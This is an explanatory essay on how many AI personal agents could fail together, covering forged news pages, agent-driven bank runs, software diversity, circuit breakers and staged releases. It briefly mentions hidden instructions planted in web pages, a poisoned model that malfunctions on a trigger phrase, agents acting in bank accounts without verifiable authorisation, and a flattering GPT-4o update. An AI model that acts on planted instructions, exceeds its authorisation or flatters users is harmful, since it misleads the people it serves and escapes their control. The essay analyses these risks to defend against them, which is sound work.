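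In a speech on 16 November 2026, Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, warned that AI agents could make runs faster still. They might detect signs of strain or a better interest rate elsewhere and move deposits automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Barr also said that large banks had already found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without authorisation the banks could verify. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reports that he spoke of runs lasting minutes and called for technical limits on agents and explicit consent to specific actions.

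Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that Muse or another agent will soon move everyone's deposits out of their banks.

The sums support some of that scepticism. Silicon Valley Bank's ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion, and about 94% of its deposits were above the government insurance limit of $250,000 per customer. Most personal savings are below that limit, so their owners have much less reason to run. If each agent moved $5,000, withdrawing $42 billion would take 8.4 million agents with accounts at the same bank, more than three times the estimated number of daily Muse users.

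A smaller bank could be more exposed, especially if agents had brought it the deposits. Suppose an online bank offers the best interest rate and 200,000 agents each move $5,000 there. Because the agents compare rates in the same way, they could withdraw that $1 billion the same afternoon a rival offers slightly more, even if no customer panicked and the news was true.

A forged report of trouble at a sound bank would do more harm than a better rate elsewhere. Depositors in 2023 acted within hours, but they still had to hear the news, decide and log in. Those delays give a bank time to issue a denial. Agents with permission to move money could remove most of the delay, though some would remain if they had to ask their users first.

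### When agents publish what they read

On its own, a common-mode failure affects only the agents that read the bad source. But personal agents also write emails, reviews and posts that other agents may read. In the Lisbon example, the agent's last step was to email the hotel. If it wrote that a strike would close the airport on Thursday, the hotel's agent might pass the warning on to other guests whose agents never read the forged page.

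Agents that publish nothing can have a similar effect. In 2008, a list of popular articles helped Google's crawler find an old story about United's bankruptcy. The newspaper's owner said visitors from Google had pushed the story onto the list, while Google said its crawler had found the story only because it was already there. A million visits by agents could likewise push a forged alert up a list that other agents consult.

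Publishing enlarges a failure. Suppose that a forged page fools 10,000 agents, each of which sends the news to ten others, and that 4% of recipients believe it and pass it on in the same way. Each fooled agent then fools 0.4 more on average. The 10,000 fool 4,000 more, who fool another 1,600, and so on, for a total of about 16,700. If 8% of recipients believe the news, the total is 50,000. If 12% do, each fooled agent fools 1.2 others, which is above the threshold for a lasting cascade.

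The shared source also makes a cascade harder to avoid. In Nagaraj and Lee's type of random network, if one agent starts with a false belief and each believer convinces 1.2 others on average, the belief dies out by chance about 69% of the time. If the source fools 10,000 agents at the start, the belief will almost certainly keep spreading from at least some of them.

Agents can also mistake copies for independent evidence. Suppose that each report of a strike is right 70% of the time and that reports of a strike and of no strike are equally likely beforehand. Three independent reports that agree would justify about 93% confidence, but three copies of one report still justify only 70%. An agent that was right to doubt the forged page might be persuaded by messages from a dozen other agents that all got the news from that page.

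Finally, copies make the error harder to correct. The AP could publicly deny its tweet, and traders who had seen it were likely to see the denial. Nobody can retract thousands of private messages between agents, and many may not name the page they came from. An agent that receives one after the forged page is gone can't inspect the original and may not know where to look for a correction.

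## Whether diversity reduces the risk

If agents fail together because they are alike, one remedy is to make them different. Engineers and economists have argued for decades about how well this works, first for aircraft and reactor software and later for office computers and banks.

### The argument over Microsoft Windows

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was a danger in itself. Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, so nearly all computers had the same weaknesses. A worm (a program that copies itself between computers) that could break into one machine could therefore break into almost any other. The Nimda and Slammer worms had already spread in this way.

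Geer and colleagues argued, as reactor engineers had, that spare copies with the same flaw give no protection against it. They therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or critical industry.

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, later listed several weaknesses in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He noted that a company running two operating systems needs more expertise and money, and that one system locked down by experts can be safer than two maintained by less expert staff. Computers with the same operating system also differ in their firewalls, antivirus software and settings. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million computers out of more than a billion possible victims. Personal agents on the same model also differ in their memories, connected accounts and users' instructions.

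Another reply is that the maker of a common system can fix it quickly for everyone. Geer and colleagues had a counterexample in the Slammer worm. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used six months earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. The reply is stronger for personal agents than it was for office computers, because a provider that runs agents on its own servers can fix them without waiting for users to install anything.

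Schneier also warned that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts, so it may be only as secure as the weakest one. This is a serious objection for a company where one infected computer can infect the rest. Personal agents belong to different people, and breaking into one usually doesn't open the others, but a weaker model still harms the people who use it. Suppose that 10 million agents run on a model with a 1% chance each year of a flaw that makes them all fail. On average, 100,000 agents fail each year. If half of the agents move to a model with a 3% chance, the average doubles to 200,000, while the largest number that one flaw can make fail drops from 10 million to 5 million. The gap between real models can be larger. In the public hijacking competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most robust one.

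There may also be too few alternatives. Bradner (2004) accepted that if an organisation used ten operating systems that shared no code, one flaw would expose only about 10% of its machines, but he doubted that anyone could find more than three such systems. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, written two years after the original report, Geer saw no great rush to diversify.

In March 2006, Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to resist worms, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). This technique generally arranges the same program differently in each computer's memory, so an attack that relies on one arrangement fails on most machines. Birman and Schneider concluded in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that a monoculture with this kind of automatic variety is a sensible defence.

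An agent provider could try something similar by varying the wording of its built-in instructions between users. This might stop some hidden instructions that work only in a particular context, but it would do little against a forged strike notice, because any agent that understands the page also takes in the false claim.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

In N-version programming, several teams write separate programs for one task and a computer takes the majority answer. Its supporters assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. The classic experiment on diversity, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this assumption.

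Students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Once a program had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran it on a million more.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases if their failures had been independent. This happened on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and on two of those eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Californian program failed on all of them. If the failures had been independent, these two programs would probably never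 have failed on the same case.

The students made the same mistakes without copying each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

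The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations based on independence overstate how reliable several versions of a program are, but not that using several versions is useless.

### Why separate work leads to shared failures

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had shown in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that such a result can occur without any contact between the programmers, as long as some inputs are harder than others.

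Let θ be the share of all possible programs that would fail on a given input. If two programs are independent random picks, both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

Chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ

Here p is the average failure rate, and p² is the joint failure rate if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard.

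Suppose that two programs each fail half the time on 1% of inputs and one time in a thousand on the other 99%. Each program's average failure rate is 0.6%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.0036% of inputs. Instead, both fail on 0.25%, about 70 times as many, and nearly all of these joint failures come from the hard 1%. The error correlation is 0.41, almost the same as the 0.40 between different models in the betting experiment. Jo and colleagues' critique of monoculture studies relies on the same effect of input difficulty.

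Extra versions still help in most cases, but less than they would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a majority vote among five programs cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, while the formula for independent failures predicts a cut of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, rather than the five predicted by the formula.

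Voting raises the error rate on any input that most models get wrong. If 60% of models would accept a certain forged alert, a model picked at random is wrong 60% of the time. A majority vote among three models picked at random is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote among 101 is wrong 98%.

A better approach is to use methods that tend to fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that programs developed by deliberately different methods can in theory fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example above, suppose that a second method has its own 1% of hard inputs, none of which are hard for the first. The chance that both fail drops from 0.25% to 0.0011%, less than a third of the rate for independent failures. Two models that judge a strike notice by its text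 probably accept the same forgeries. An agent that checks the notice against live departure data could also fail, but for different reasons.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether software diversity is worthwhile. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Airbus used separately written software on several of its aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have had to limit the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch errors in the specification. Littlewood and his colleagues found no reports of a catastrophic software failure in the safety-critical systems that used diverse programs, but they had too little data to say whether the makers could have achieved the same reliability more cheaply in another way.

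Cost used to be the main obstacle to N-version programming, since three versions of a program cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have begun to experiment with many versions again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Cheaper versions won't necessarily be more independent, especially if one model writes them all.

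### Recent tests with mixed models

Using more providers can reduce only the part of the correlation that comes from the model, and recent tests suggest that even this reduction is limited. Ross and colleagues randomly drew groups of two to eight models from the seven in their trading panel and averaged each group's behaviour, excluding the sensible response to mispricing. The variance of the remaining behaviour was 0.021 for a single model. They calculated that averaging any number of such models could not bring it below 0.010, so mixing models could remove at most about half of it.

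Chen tested whether a group of models can outperform its best member. On a hard set of questions, the best of 15 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 85% of the time, and at least one of the 15 was right 97% of the time. Always knowing which model to trust would therefore have added 12 percentage points, but nobody knows that in advance. On an easier mix of questions, Chen asked GPT-5-mini to pick a model for each one, and it always picked the model with the best overall record. Four selection methods achieved almost none of the possible gain. A varied group beat repeated answers from one model when quality was equal, but it rarely beat the best single model.

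A mixed population of agents can be safer even if nobody knows beforehand which model will be right. If half of all travellers use a model that a forged page doesn't fool, they keep their Thursday flights. This helps the airline and the other passengers, who face a smaller rush, but it doesn't help the travellers whose agents relied on the page.

A mixed panel of models can also check an agent's actions before they take effect. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) reports a test of this on proposed changes to computer systems. The panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single checking agent, although the panel members also had different roles and some could veto a change.

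None of these tests exposed a large, mixed population of personal agents to the same false source. The closest work is on markets, where Kohli found that increasing the number of providers barely changed market-wide selling.

Providers might also be able to train copies of one model to behave less alike. Begin and colleagues found that preference training made copies' errors much more similar, which suggests that a different kind of training could preserve some variety. It would have to do so without making the copies less accurate.

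### Varying tools, instructions and timing

Different models may still depend on the same tools. The LiteLLM incident showed how one compromised library can reach agents that run on several companies' models. Using two shopping connectors from different makers gives little protection if both contain that library, so a provider that wants variety has to check what software the products share.

Giving agents different instructions is easier than giving them different models. When researchers assigned different roles to ten copies of one model, the copies' mistakes were less alike. Small changes to the input can have a similar effect. In a follow-up to Knight and Leveson's experiment, described by Littlewood and colleagues, Ammann and Knight took cases that had made programs fail and reran the programs on slightly altered versions. Depending on the fault, the chance that a program failed again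 ranged from zero to 99%. In the same way, an agent could word its question differently and ask again before it spends money. This would catch errors that depend on the wording, but not those caused by a convincing falsehood.

Even identical copies of a program can protect against its faults if they run at slightly different times. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, whose systems ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines. These systems survived 82% of software failures because many faults appear only when a computer is in an unusual internal state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state at once.

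The times at which personal agents check the news also affect how many of them see a forgery. Suppose a forged alert stays online for six hours, starting at a random time of day. If every agent checks once a day at 8 am, there is a 25% chance that all of them see the forgery and a 75% chance that none do. If the checks are spread evenly over the day, about a quarter of the agents see it every time. The average share of agents that see it is the same, but the worst case falls from all of them to about a quarter. However, spreading the checks means some users hear about real alerts later, and it gives no protection if the forgery stays online all week, because every agent will check during that time.

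### One source or ten

The number of sources an agent reads is easier to change than its model, but the effect depends on what the agent does when the sources disagree. Suppose a million agents follow news about Lisbon airport, and there are ten news sites. On any day, each site has a 1% chance of carrying a false strike report, independently of the others, and agents believe what they read.

| What the agents do | Chance that a given agent is misled on a given day | Agents misled by one false report | Chance that all million are misled on the same day |
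|---|---|---|---|
| Each reads one site, with 100,000 agents per site | 1% | 100,000 | Practically zero |
| All read ten sites and act on any one report | 9.6% | 1,000,000 | 9.6% |
| All read ten sites and act only if at least six agree | 1 in 5 billion | None | 1 in 5 billion |

If one report is enough to trigger action, reading ten sites instead of one makes each agent nearly ten times as likely to be misled, and an attacker who controls the least secure of the ten can mislead every agent.

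Under the majority rule, the agents are just as alike, since they all read the same pages and reach the same decision. Their errors have a correlation of 1, yet this is by far the safest of the three populations, because a high correlation does little harm when the shared error is rare enough.

That safety depends on the sites being independent. If all ten reprint stories from one news agency, and the agency sends out a false strike report one day in 1,000, every agent is misled on those days, whichever rule it follows. The majority rule's failure rate rises from one day in 5 billion to one in 1,000. Agents therefore need to know where a report originated, not just how many sites carry it.

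The majority rule can also make every agent react late. If a strike is real but only three sites have reported it so far, all million agents keep their users on the Thursday flight. This would also be a common-mode failure, although it is harder to notice because the agents take no action.

### How safer members can make a riskier whole

*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that banking has a similar problem: when banks spread their investments, each becomes less likely to fail, but a joint failure becomes more likely.

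The basic model has two banks and two independent assets. Each asset is equally likely to end up at any value from 0 to s, and a bank fails if its holdings are worth less than d. If each bank holds a different asset, each fails with probability d/s, and both fail with probability (d/s)². If each bank instead holds half of each asset, it fails only when the average value of the two assets is below d, which has probability 2(d/s)². But the banks now have identical holdings, so they always fail together, and the chance of a joint failure is twice what it was when they held different assets.

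The same thing can happen with AI agents. Suppose there are three models, and each accepts 10% of forged pages, independently of the others. At first, a third of agents use each model. Then every provider improves its product by consulting all three models and following the majority. The table compares this with Wagner's banks when d is a tenth of s.

| Event | Before diversifying | After diversifying |
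|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 2% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 2% |
| A forged page fools a given agent | 10% | 2.8% |
| A forged page fools every agent | 0.1% | 2.8% |

Each user is better off with the panel of three models, and the total number of agents fooled falls by almost three-quarters. But a page that fools everyone is 28 times as likely. A provider that tested only its own agent would see the improvement but not this increased risk.

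Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is when everyone fails together. In the banking example, diversification is better unless a joint failure adds more than 16 times the cost of a single bank's failure. If each fooled agent buys one wrong ticket, the harm grows in proportion to the number of agents, and the panel is clearly better. But the old arrangement might be safer if a million simultaneous rebookings would bring down an airline's booking system.

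Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, object that Wagner's conclusion depends on how one measures risk. The two banks together own the same assets before and after they diversify, so the chance that their combined holdings fall below the combined threshold doesn't change. Cadenas and colleagues prefer value at risk, a standard measure of how much a bank could lose at a chosen level of confidence, and find no extra danger to the system by that measure. Their argument works best if a healthy bank can cover a failing one's losses. It is less convincing for personal agents, because one traveller's correct booking doesn't fix another's wrong one.

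*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studies the same conflict from a regulator's point of view. The mix of assets that suits each bank may differ from the mix that best prevents several banks from failing at once. *A plan for better banking* (Harvard Gazette, 2011) explains that a regulator may therefore make the whole system more dangerous by making individual banks safer.

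The danger comes from agents all diversifying in the same way, so one solution is to give each agent a different mix of sources. In the example of the ten news sites, each agent could read three sites chosen at random and act if at least two report a strike. An agent would then be misled about one day in 3,400, compared with one in 100 when it reads a single site. One false report would mislead no agents, and two would mislead about 67,000. If three sites correctly reported a real strike, about 18% of agents would act immediately, whereas none would under the majority rule. Random selection is less safe for each user than a majority of ten independent sites, but it makes the whole population much less likely to be wrong at the same time.

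### Why users still choose the same model

Even if a mixed population is safer, users may not create one on their own. In a discussion of software viruses, Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, called the extra risk of using a popular product its "monoculture penalty". People who choose the product consider their own penalty, but their choice also makes the product a more attractive target, which raises the penalty for its other users. The people choosing have no reason to avoid that harm, and the other users have no practical way to pay them to choose something else.

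Suppose that model A is worth €100 a year to each user and model B is worth €90. Joint failures cost each user €9 a year multiplied by the share of the population on the same model. If everyone uses A, each person gets €91. Anyone who switches to B alone gets only €90, so nobody switches. If a quarter of users moved to B, those who stayed with A would get €93.25 and those who moved would get €87.75. The average would rise to about €91.88, but the quarter who moved would be worse off than when everyone used A.

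This improvement is less than €1 per person, which wouldn't justify much intervention. It would be larger if joint failures also harmed people who don't use agents, such as customers who can't reach an overloaded airline. With a penalty of more than €10, some users would leave A for their own benefit, though still fewer than would be best for the group. If model B were worth only €80, the best outcome would be for everyone to use A despite the penalty. A rule like Geer and colleagues' 50% limit would then force half of the users onto a much worse product.

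Providers are better placed than users to add variety, because a company with millions of agents suffers more of the damage when they all fail together. It can vary their sources, checking times and built-in instructions without asking anyone to accept a weaker model. But it has little reason to care whether its agents fail on the same day as a rival's, and no company can prevent that on its own.

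## Whether circuit breakers and staged releases reduce the risk

Circuit breakers and staged releases are meant to stop a shared failure while it is still small, without making the agents any less alike. A circuit breaker automatically pauses or slows activity when a measurement crosses a threshold. In a staged release, a company gives an update to a small share of users first and extends it to more only if no fault appears. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, and a software failure in 2024 showed what can happen when a company releases an update without stages.

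### How stock-market breakers work

US exchanges introduced market-wide breakers in 1988, after the crash of the previous October. Under the current rules, they compare the S&P 500 with its closing level on the previous day:

| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Share trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Share trading stops for the rest of the day |

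From 3:25 pm, only the 20% rule applies, because the market closes at 4 pm. During a halt, investors can check the news and brokers can look for buyers. Trading then restarts with an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price.

Regulators added price bands for individual shares after the 2010 Flash Crash. A large company's shares generally can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the past five minutes. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. These bands would have prevented the trades at 60% discounts during the crash.

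The price bands can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, they halted trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket, but this is hard when some of those shares have stopped trading. A circuit breaker for personal agents could cause similar problems if it paused flight changes while other agents kept cancelling the matching hotel rooms.

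### Whether halts calm traders or make them rush

The market-wide circuit breaker stopped US trading on four days in March 2020, each time at the 7% threshold. The S&P 500 closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on those days, so prices often kept falling after trading restarted, but the losses never reached the 13% threshold. An industry working group concluded that the halts had helped to calm the market without causing harm. Nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

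Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which investors who expect a halt sell early to avoid being locked in, and enough early sales trigger the halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

The best-known example is China's circuit breaker, which took effect on 4 January 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on the first day, reaching the second about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both again, and the market closed after about a quarter of an hour of trading. The securities regulator withdrew the breaker that evening. It said the breaker had produced a magnet effect but hadn't been the main cause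 of the fall.

The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. But investors also had other reasons to sell that week, because China's currency was falling and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index rose by about 2% on 8 January, after the regulator had both withdrawn the breaker and announced new limits on those shareholders' sales. On 11 January it fell by about 5% with no breaker in force. The breaker may have sped up the falls, but it can't have been the only cause.

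Studies of single shares also disagree. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that prices in Taiwan sped up as they approached the upper daily limit, but the evidence for this was weak at the lower limit, where panic selling should appear. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. Traders may rush less when they expect to be locked out for only a few minutes, although the two markets also differed in other ways.

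A circuit breaker with a published threshold could set off the surge it was meant to stop if users tell their personal agents to act before any pause begins. Agents could rush to do so much faster than people.

### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent customers a small file describing new attack techniques. The file made the software look for a 21st piece of data when it had only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, Microsoft estimated. Many couldn't start up properly to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

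An update caused this common-mode failure. No attacker was involved, and no computer infected another. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, so diversity did help organisations that used them. The 8.5 million affected computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines. A product with a small market share can still cause worldwide disruption if airlines, hospitals and banks all depend on it.

CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the main program, but it didn't stage these smaller files, because they were meant to respond quickly to new threats. It also had reason to think the file was safe, since similar files had worked since March. But none of those files had used the 21st piece of data, so the mismatch stayed hidden. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1% of those computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the fault would have been obvious within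 minutes. The company introduced staged releases for such files afterwards.

### What staging can catch

Suppose a fault in personal agents causes 1,000 harmful actions a second. If a circuit breaker takes five minutes to detect the fault, 300,000 harmful actions get through. If the fault comes from an update that the provider releases first to 1% of 10 million agents, only 100,000 agents are exposed. If each of those agents took one harmful action, the breaker would have to trip in under 100 seconds to allow fewer than that.

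Staged releases only work for things that a provider sends out, such as models, built-in instructions and connectors. They don't protect against a forged travel alert, which reaches agents on old and new versions alike. They would also miss a fault that appears only later, such as a poisoned model that malfunctions when it reads a certain phrase.

Staged releases can easily reveal crashes, but they may miss less obvious failures, such as mistaken purchases. Suppose that 1% of agents normally fail at some task each day, and the provider compares 100,000 agents on an update with 100,000 on the old version. Each group should have about 1,000 failures, and the two totals will typically differ by about 45 by chance. If the update makes one extra agent in 1,000 fail, the 100 additional failures are barely noticeable. If it makes one extra agent in 10,000 fail, the ten additional failures cannot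 be distinguished from chance, but a full release to 10 million agents will cause 1,000 extra failures a day. Staged releases can also miss problems that nobody is measuring. For example, OpenAI tested its flattering GPT-4o update on a small share of users, and the results looked good.

Staging also delays repairs. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warns that attackers can study a security patch to discover the flaw it fixes, which endangers anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of being faulty and harming every agent that receives it. Releasing it to all 10 million agents at once causes an expected 100,000 failures. Releasing it to only 1% of them for the first day cuts that to 1,000 but leaves 9.9 million agents without the patch. If attackers would compromise more than 1% of those agents during that day,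 immediate release is safer.

### Kohli's comparison of remedies

Kohli tested several remedies in the simulated market of investment agents, where automatic risk checks were the main cause of market-wide selling. The agents managed 5% of the market, and Kohli compared each run with a remedy to an otherwise identical run without it. The comparison measured tail liquidation, the market-wide fall that agents cause over five days in the worst 1% of cases. Figures after ± are margins of error.

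| Remedy | Change in tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% ± 5 |
| Three equal model providers | +2% ± 5 |
| Views that depend more on the client | +3% ± 3 to +6% ± 3 |
| Random noise in each agent's views | 0% ± 3 to +12% ± 4 |
| Trades spread over two days | −10% ± 8 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 |
| Trades spread over ten days | −36% ± 10 |
| Moderately varied risk rules | −43% ± 17 |
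| Strongly varied risk rules | −52% ± 6 |
| Loose participation breaker | −27% ± 9 |
| Medium participation breaker | −35% ± 4 |
| Tight participation breaker | −59% ± 8 |
| Five-day trades, strongly varied rules and medium breaker | −63% ± 4 |
| The same three, plus ten providers and more client-specific views | −62% ± 8 |

Once the agents' combined orders pass a threshold, the participation breaker limits how much they can trade that day but doesn't stop trading. The medium version trips when the orders reach 20% of normal daily volume and then caps them at 10%.

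Adding noise to the agents' views to make them less alike made results worse. At the highest setting, agents replaced their clients' holdings about 11 times a year instead of once. This cost clients the equivalent of 2.3 percentage points of return a year and made tail liquidation 12% worse. The noise did not vary the risk checks, which still required many agents to sell on the same day.

Giving agents different risk limits and different ways of estimating volatility works well when they sell because the market has become volatile, since they no longer all reach their limits together. In a market where every agent followed a volatility rule, varying the risk checks in this way cut tail liquidation by 65%, while spreading trades over five days cut it by 19%. For agents that sell after a loss, spreading out trades cut tail liquidation by 34%, and varying the checks made no clear difference.

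The combination cut tail liquidation by 63%, less than the 76% or so expected if the three remedies had independent effects, so the remedies overlap. Varied rules alone cut it by 52%, so most of the benefit came from a change that providers could make before any crisis. The medium breaker restricted trading on 14.6% of days by itself but on only 0.7% in the combination, because the other two remedies made it less necessary. The tight breaker was almost as effective as the whole combination but restricted trading on more than half of all days.

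The combination also helped against false information. When a false report made every provider's agents too pessimistic for five days, the combination reduced the resulting fall from 1.22% to 0.64%. In the replay of the 2020 crash, with agents managing 10% of the market, it reduced the extra fall from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, though the margin of error on the 2.5-point figure was 2.6 points.

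Kohli repeated the main test under 14 other sets of assumptions, and the combination cut tail liquidation by 59% to 70% each time. It had no clear effect on clients' returns. But all the variations kept the same basic structure, in which automatic selling causes the falls, so it isn't surprising that slowing and varying that selling works best.

A provider could make personal agents less likely to all act at once by giving them different thresholds. If every agent rebooks a flight when the chance of a strike passes 50%, a forecast that rises from 45% to 55% triggers all of them. If their thresholds are spread evenly between 30% and 70%, the same rise triggers only a quarter. A forged notice that the airport has definitely closed would still pass every threshold. Making the agents act more slowly is more useful in that case, because someone has time to discover the forgery before most of the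 tickets change.

### Designing a breaker for personal agents

A stock-market circuit breaker needs only one public number, a price index. Personal agents have no such index, so somebody has to decide what a circuit breaker for them should measure.

For the forged Lisbon alert, a sensible signal would be the number of agents about to rebook passengers away from Lisbon on Thursday. Providers could count these bookings after the model chooses them but before the software pays. Counting agents that had read a particular page would be less reliable, because an attacker can put the same forgery at many addresses. But a record of what the agents had read would help investigators find the cause after the breaker tripped.

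No single company can see how many changes all the companies' agents are planning. Suppose agents normally make 200 booking changes an hour at an airline, and a total of 1,000 should trigger a pause. If the agents at each of three companies plan 800 changes in an hour, the total is 2,400, but each company sees a number below the threshold. The airline would see all the changes, but only as they arrived, and perhaps without knowing which came from agents.

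Kohli proposes a way to combine the figures without sharing clients' records. Each company adds up its own clients' trades, and a method called secure aggregation reveals only the total for all companies. The companies also add enough random noise to hide any one client's trades. In simulations scaled to represent 10 million clients, a breaker that used the noisy total worked as well as one that used the exact total. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, false trips caused by the noise raised the share of days with restricted trading by 23 percentage points.

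That breaker needed one total a day, but a breaker for bookings would need about one a minute. More frequent totals generally require more noise for the same privacy. Companies would also have to agree on categories, which is harder for flights, hotels and concert tickets than for trades in 20 shares.

The next choice is the threshold. If the normal rate is 200 changes an hour, a threshold of 1,000 an hour leaves room for busy days. If the forgery causes 1,000 planned changes a minute and companies combine their figures every minute, the breaker should trip after one or two minutes, with perhaps 2,000 tickets changed. But a forgery that fooled 700 agents an hour would never trip it and would cause nearly 118,000 wrong bookings in a week. A lower threshold would catch this slower failure but cause more false alarms.

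Any such threshold detects only that agents are acting together, and a genuine strike would produce the same surge as a false report. The pause therefore has to be mild enough to be acceptable when the news is true. It could cover only paid changes to Thursday's Lisbon flights and leave agents free to search, warn their users and prepare bookings. Users could still confirm a change themselves after seeing a message that many agents were reacting to the same unconfirmed report. Passengers due to leave within a few hours might need an exemption.

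During the pause, providers would check the report against the airport's original notice or live departure data. If it is false, they can cancel the waiting changes. If it is true, they should stagger the 58,000 bookings rather than release them all in the same second. They could release 1% first to see whether the airline's system copes, then the rest in random order at about 1,000 a minute, which would take around an hour. Random order also removes the reward for joining the queue early, which gives agents less reason to rush before a halt.

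If the check is inconclusive, the pause should still end after a fixed time, and each user should then decide what to do. An open-ended pause could do more harm than the forgery, because passengers might miss their chance to avoid a real strike.

The cost of false alarms depends mostly on how common real disruptions are. Suppose the breaker trips for 20 real strikes and storms a year, delaying 60,000 travellers each time. If 1% of them lose a seat to someone who booked by hand, at a cost of €200 each, false alarms cost €2.4 million a year. If the breaker also prevents 58,000 wrong changes at €60 each whenever a forgery appears, it saves about €3.5 million per forgery. It therefore saves more than it costs only if forgeries appear more than about twice every three years. This estimate excludes damage to the airline, which might justify a breaker even if forgeries are rarer. It also excludes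 the gain to passengers who got the lost seats, which makes the true cost of a false alarm smaller.

### The stop switch as a shared weakness

A switch that can stop every agent is also a common point of failure. CrowdStrike's security software crashed 8.5 million computers because they all installed updates from the same source. An attacker who gained control of a central stop switch could cut millions of users off from their agents without manipulating any of the models.

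If a surge of bookings trips the breaker, an attacker might be able to cause one without breaking in, by using fake accounts or a forged alert, and then profit while other people's agents were frozen. A company could also send false totals, by mistake or to hold up its rivals. Kohli's privacy analysis assumes that companies run the aggregation correctly, and it leaves open how to check the numbers they put in. Limiting how much any company can add to the total would help, but it would also hide a real fault at a very large provider.

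Designers also have to choose what agents do when they lose contact with the switch. If the agents stop, an outage at the switch stops all of them, but if they continue, an attacker can disable the breaker by cutting the connection. The better choice probably depends on the action. For example, an agent could keep reordering groceries but hold back a large bank transfer.

A safer arrangement would limit the central service to publishing a warning when one type of action surged. Each provider's own software could then pause that action for a few minutes. The warning would expire automatically unless more than one organisation approved an extension. Providers that wrote their own pause software would be less likely to share a bug, though some might respond slowly or ignore the warning.

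### Harm that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring can't protect against irreversible harm. In their model of safeguards that operate while agents are running, the chance of an eventual irreversible disaster depends only on how often the underlying events occur, whatever the monitors do. They conclude that only changes made beforehand work, such as removing a dangerous ability or reducing dependence on one model.

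If irreversible disasters occur at random at a rate of 2% a year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. Better monitoring changes this chance only if it lowers the annual rate, and the argument depends on the assumption that it can't. Nagaraj and Lee state this assumption explicitly in their single-agent model, where review cannot intercept the irreversible action.

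A circuit breaker can't undo some of the things personal agents do, such as sending a passport number to a criminal. A breaker that reacts to a surge also can't stop the earliest actions in that surge, so the first 2,000 passengers in the Lisbon example get the wrong tickets however well the breaker works.

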